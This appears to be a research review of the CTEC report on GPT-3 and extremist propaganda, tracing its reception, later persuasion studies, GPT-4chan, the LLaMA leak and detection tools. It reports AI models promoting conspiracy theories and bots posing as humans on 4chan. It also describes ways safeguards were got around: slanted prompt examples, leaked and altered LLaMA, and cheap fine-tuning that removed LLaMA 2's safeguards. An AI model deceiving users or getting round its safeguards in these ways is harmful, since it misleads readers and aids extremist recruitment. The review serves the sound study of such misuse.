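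These results strongly support CTEC's claim that synthetic extremist text can pass as real, but they give less support to the claim that producing it takes almost no effort. The model produced a lot of obviously unusable text, and most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the group's language had corrected mistakes, such as locations that didn't fit the story. Longer texts needed more correction. The guide therefore concludes that a group would have to fine-tune a powerful model to mass-produce convincing propaganda, because each movement has its own vocabulary and habits. So the technical obstacle that McGuffie and Newhouse thought GPT-3 had removed partly remained, at least for models of that period.

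### Later tests of persuasion

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with a model much newer than GPT-3 can change what people believe. They recruited 3,996 Americans for four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it.

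The first study, with 1,092 participants, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. This is roughly what CTEC meant by a copycat model. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The average changes were similar in size, but large changes toward disbelief were more common. 16% of those who heard arguments against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

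The standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, was almost as effective. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. A provider's control over a model therefore protects users only if the provider restricts this behavior. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase dropped to 4.6 points, while its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory.

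These safeguards would not help against someone who runs a model without them, but correcting false claims might. In the first study, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. However, a recruit on an extremist forum is unlikely to get such a correction. The participants also began undecided and talked to the model one on one, so the results may not carry over to people who already hold extreme views or to a forum full of synthetic posts.

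Models can also weaken conspiracy beliefs soon after an act of political violence. A separate paper, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), studied people who held conspiratorial views about one of two events: 472 after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both experiments, a conversation in which the model argued against those views reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation.

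The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, which is closer to radicalization as CTEC defined it. The conversations had no effect on this support, but it was already very low in every group and had little room to fall. The result also does not show whether a model could raise it.

Trying to raise people's support for violence would be hard to justify ethically, but researchers can try it with AI agents. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found that persuasion by other agents made agents' beliefs more extreme and increased the money and time they would commit to a cause. Support for violent protest at first fell with or without persuasion, but after about ten turns of conversation it was slightly higher among the agents that had faced persuasion. This is weak evidence about people, since a language model's answers can change with the text it is given,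 as GPT-3's did after three slanted examples about QAnon.

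## How was the report received, and did its warnings come true?

Technology outlets covered the GPT-3 report within days of its release on September 9, 2020. According to Phillips, McGuffie and Newhouse told The Register how easily they had gotten GPT-3 to write extremist text and how they would reduce the risk.

### Press coverage in 2020

Gizmodo Australia focused on the QAnon experiment, which it described as teaching the model "to believe" the conspiracy theory. It reported Newhouse's call for "better norms, education, and policy" and his view that OpenAI had taken good steps against misuse. However, it mistakenly referred to training, which made the experiment sound more laborious than it was.

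Kyle Wiggers of VentureBeat quoted the report at length but framed it around the coming US presidential election, which he thought made its findings urgent. McGuffie and Newhouse had studied recruitment into violent extremism and had no data on voters. Wiggers also wrote that GPT-3's manifestos could give practical instruction, such as how to make weapons. The researchers had made that point about manifestos in general, and the ones GPT-3 wrote for them were polemics.

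Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the study accurately in one sentence of her 2020 Atlantic article, *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*. She had GPT-3 write parts of the article, in which she also predicted that "hostile countries" would soon develop copycat versions of GPT-3, whereas CTEC had worried mainly about extremists. DiResta came to the subject after studying fake journalists invented by Russian military intelligence. Editors had exposed them partly because they plagiarized, a clue that propagandists no longer leave if they can generate new text.

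### How scholars used the report

The best-known academic work to draw on the report is Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of ever larger language models. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a model that strings words together based on how often they occur together, without any reference to meaning.

Bender and colleagues first used the report to show how a language model's text can seem coherent, by reprinting GPT-3's answers about the Wagner Group. People who read a text in their own language automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has neither, so readers supply the coherence themselves. The example suits their argument well because the answers read like a confident short biography of Dmitry Utkin, despite their errors.

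McGuffie and Newhouse had treated the same answers as evidence of "deep knowledge", which Bender and colleagues deny that any language model has. The disagreement makes little difference to the risk, because if readers assume that a person wrote every fluent post, they will think a forum full of synthetic posts is full of people.

On deliberate misuse, Bender and colleagues repeated CTEC's scenario of extremists filling recruitment boards with synthetic text, but added no new evidence for it. They expected this to harm the recruits first and then, probably more severely, the victims of any violence the recruits committed.

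In the CREST guide, Stephane Baele, who studies extremist communication at UCLouvain in Belgium, described the report as a first exploration and called it "much-needed." He wrote that other studies of malicious use had not seriously considered extremist propaganda. He misidentifies the model as GPT-2, but he is right that CTEC did not test fine-tuning, which is true of its work with GPT-3. His own experiments with expert readers addressed that gap.

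Any effect on policy is harder to find. On his research page, Newhouse lists 28 citations for the report. Under "Policy Influence" he restates its findings and names no law, rule or company decision that came from it.

### What OpenAI did

In June 2020, three months before the report came out, OpenAI named radicalization as a reason to end a user's access, so the report's publication did not prompt the rule. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had piloted the API before its launch, VentureBeat reported, and could have raised the subject then. Later that September, responding to a different study on offensive output from language models in general, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2020) that toxicity was a "hard, industry-wide issue" and that the company had updated its published answers about the API to address it.

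In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waitlist for the API. Until then it had protected GPT-3 from misuse largely by choosing who could use it, and now it had to rely more on filters. It offered developers a free content filter and was testing filters for particular kinds of content with some customers. Its new guidelines barred hate, violence and other subjects, according to VentureBeat.

These measures resemble the strong restrictions that CTEC had recommended, but OpenAI also had a commercial motive for them. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company wrote that basic safety research had made its systems considerably more useful commercially. It also reported that misuse of its API often took "different forms than we feared most". It said that existing evaluation methods had limits, which it was trying to overcome with new benchmarks and classifiers (programs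 that sort text into categories).

That experience is a reason to be cautious about any forecast made before a product has many users, including CTEC's. But OpenAI could observe only people using its own service, so it would not have seen anyone running a copycat model.

### The report resurfaces after ChatGPT

The trade publication OODA Loop summarized the report in *GPT-3, Neural Language Models and The Risks of Radicalization* on November 29, 2022, a day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2023, Hsu and Thompson cited CTEC's findings as an early warning about the technology behind ChatGPT in their New York Times article, *Disinformation Researchers Raise Alarms About A.I. Chatbots*.

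They also described a newer test in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ChatGPT to write content promoting 100 false narratives. ChatGPT complied about 80% of the time. When the Times repeated the experiment with a sample of the questions, it complied with 33%. NewsGuard attributed the difference to OpenAI's constant changes to the program. The narratives concerned vaccines, partisan news and Russian and Chinese propaganda, so neither figure specifically measures compliance with requests for extremist content.

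Brooke Borel opened Undark's *How Does ChatGPT — and Its Maker — Handle Vaccine Conspiracies?* (2023) with GPT-3's answers praising Q. She left out the slanted examples that had produced them, so a reader would think GPT-3 gave such answers by default. ChatGPT rejected the conspiracy theories Borel asked it about, including one about vaccine microchips. It also refused a request that NewsGuard had used successfully to get vaccine disinformation.

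Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Borel how the company had trained the model to behave this way. In the original research, 40 contractors wrote ideal responses to users' prompts and ranked the model's responses. OpenAI told them to flag conspiracy theories but let them decide what counted as one. Lowe expected people to keep finding ways around each fix. Borel asked her questions directly, without CTEC's slanted examples, so her results do not show whether CTEC's method would still have worked.

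The tools OpenAI offered to others were weaker. Hsu and Thompson reported that its free moderation tool covered hate and violence but had limited support for languages other than English. It would therefore have been less useful against text like CTEC's Russian samples. OpenAI had also just released a detector, the kind of tool CTEC wanted developers to supply with their models. It caught only 26% of machine-written text, mislabeled 9% of human-written text, and performed poorly on text under 1,000 characters, which would include most forum posts.

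With error rates like these, CTEC's idea of treating a few warnings about one account as grounds for suspicion doesn't work. If the errors fall at random, an account with 50 human-written posts has about an 84% chance of receiving at least three warnings. If an analyst waited for nine warnings instead, about 93% of fully automated accounts would reach that threshold, compared with only 3% of human ones. But on a platform where one account in a hundred is automated, more than three-quarters of the accounts with nine warnings would still belong to people.

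In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" related to cyberattacks. The hackers it caught had mostly asked for help that looked harmless and had probably used the results elsewhere. A propagandist could likewise ask for a translation or a smoother paragraph, and a company would find it hard to tell such requests from ordinary use.

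### GPT-4chan

The first prominent test of the copycat warning came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, released the model GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model far smaller than GPT-3, on a public collection of more than 134 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board (Vee, 2022, *Automated Trolling*). The board is notorious for racism, misogyny and conspiracy theories.

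Kilcher then set up bots that used the model to post on the board, where they made about 30,000 posts in a few days. The posts he had trained it on span three and a half years and average roughly 105,000 a day. If "a few days" means three, his bots were posting at about a tenth of the board's usual rate.

The regular users took several days to identify the bots. Everyone on the board is anonymous, and its users already suspected government agents of posting there, so they had to work out what kind of intruder they were dealing with. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and sent them back. McGuffie and Newhouse had suggested that extremists' distrust of outsiders might limit the use of synthetic text. On this board, that distrust led users to expose the bots, but it also made the bots take longer to identify.

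Kilcher called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He also wanted to discredit TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions meant to measure whether a model answers truthfully. GPT-4chan beat better-known models on it. Critics replied that he could have made this point without releasing the model. Percy Liang, an AI researcher at Stanford, published a statement condemning the model's deployment, and 360 people had signed it by July 5. Hugging Face, which hosted GPT-4chan, made the model harder to access.

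Baele and Brace (2024) write in *AI Extremism*, a review for the research network VOX-Pol, that Kilcher used GPT-3. Vee is more convincing on this point, citing a critic who noted that OpenAI would have banned Kilcher for trying. Kilcher's use of a model that OpenAI did not control makes the case more relevant to CTEC's warning, because it let him avoid OpenAI's safeguards.

The episode supports CTEC's prediction that one person could fill a forum with extremist text. Baele and Brace call it an accidental case of "platform boosting", in which synthetic posts make a forum look busier than it is, and report that real users were puzzled by the board's sudden popularity. The episode provides little evidence about radicalization, because Kilcher was not recruiting anyone, the board's users were already immersed in extremist material, and nobody measured whether the bots changed their beliefs.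 Kilcher also used fine-tuning, CTEC's method from 2019, instead of the few-shot prompting that had alarmed CTEC in 2020.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download it. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) reports that within two weeks of the leak, users had altered the model to get around its safeguards and were sharing instructions. They posted screenshots of chatbots that made antisemitic claims or played insulting caricatures of a Black woman and a young left-wing activist. Others made bots that wrote violent sexual stories. Meta asked for the link to be taken down, but modified versions kept circulating.

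This is closer to what CTEC feared than GPT-4chan was, because users of a far-right forum were running a capable model outside its maker's control. Most of the chatbots Siegel describes, however, seem to have been made for the users' own entertainment. He argues that they could harden prejudice and desensitize people to violence, but he worked from screenshots and could not measure either effect.

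Extremists soon no longer needed leaks, because Meta released the next version, LLaMA 2, for anyone to download. Baele and Brace describe how Palisade Research, a company that studies AI risks, removed the model's safeguards with cheap fine-tuning. The altered model would write hate speech and help plan a killing. McGuffie and Newhouse had imagined someone rebuilding GPT-3 without its restrictions, but by 2023 a user could download a finished model and remove its restrictions.

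### Documented use up to 2024

For their review, Baele and Brace chose five cases of people using generative AI for extremist propaganda. Only GPT-4chan consisted mainly of text.

| Case | Material | Apparent purpose | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Text | Provocation by a researcher | About 30,000 posts |
| War in Gaza, from 2023 | Faked footage and posters from Hamas's armed wing and al-Qaeda supporters; antisemitic memes on far-right channels | War propaganda and hatred | Not given |
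| Campaign for the preacher Muhammad Qasim | Faked video, images and voices in several languages | Presenting him as the Mahdi, a prophesied Islamic leader | Over 540 million TikTok views for three hashtags |
| Dublin riots, November 2023 | Images | Glorifying the rioters | Not given |
| Russian-backed operations in West Africa | Faked video | Nationalist and anti-Western messages | Not given |

The Qasim figure is large, but it counts views of everything posted under the three hashtags, and a view does not mean that anyone was persuaded. The campaign is also the best example of generative AI being used to put propaganda into several languages, which CTEC had tested with its Russian prompts. Baele and Brace add that users of 4chan's board had begun sharing text written by racist versions of LLaMA, but they do not estimate how much.

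Generated text may be scarce among the recorded cases partly because it is harder to notice. Many of the Dublin images were obvious fakes, and their makers did not try to hide it. A convincing generated forum post looks like any other post, so nobody would add it to a list of cases.

Extremists also have reasons to limit their use of AI. Baele and Brace argue that a group that depends on religious authority could lose that authority if followers learned that a machine had written its teachings. They expect a group like ISIS to have people write its central doctrine and to use AI for magazines and the accounts of unofficial supporters. A group that is losing ground may accept more risk. These predictions are based on the groups' incentives, and the five cases are too few to test them.

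The terrorism researcher Miron Lakomy took a more skeptical view in 2023. He asked mainstream AI tools for terrorist material and got logos and pictures of invented fighters, but nothing explicitly hateful or violent, and he concluded that many of the tools were of little use to terrorists. Baele and Brace reply that he judged a changing technology at one moment and overlooked how quickly capable models become public. The LLaMA leak supports their reply, since anyone whose request ChatGPT refuses can turn to a model without its safeguards.

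The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* raises a deeper objection, endorsing the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations. If so, cheaper text will not make them much more effective. Similarly, DiResta had reported that the Russian front she studied placed many articles in Western publications, but very few reached a mass audience.

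Small extremist groups may be in a different position from a state with paid staff. Baele and Brace quote Lakomy himself as saying that a shortage of skilled media workers is one of the main bottlenecks in terrorist communication online, and a language model can relieve that shortage. It cannot attract readers by itself, unless CTEC was right that a forum that looks busy will draw them in. Kilcher's experiment could not test this, because his bots posted on a board that already had a large audience.
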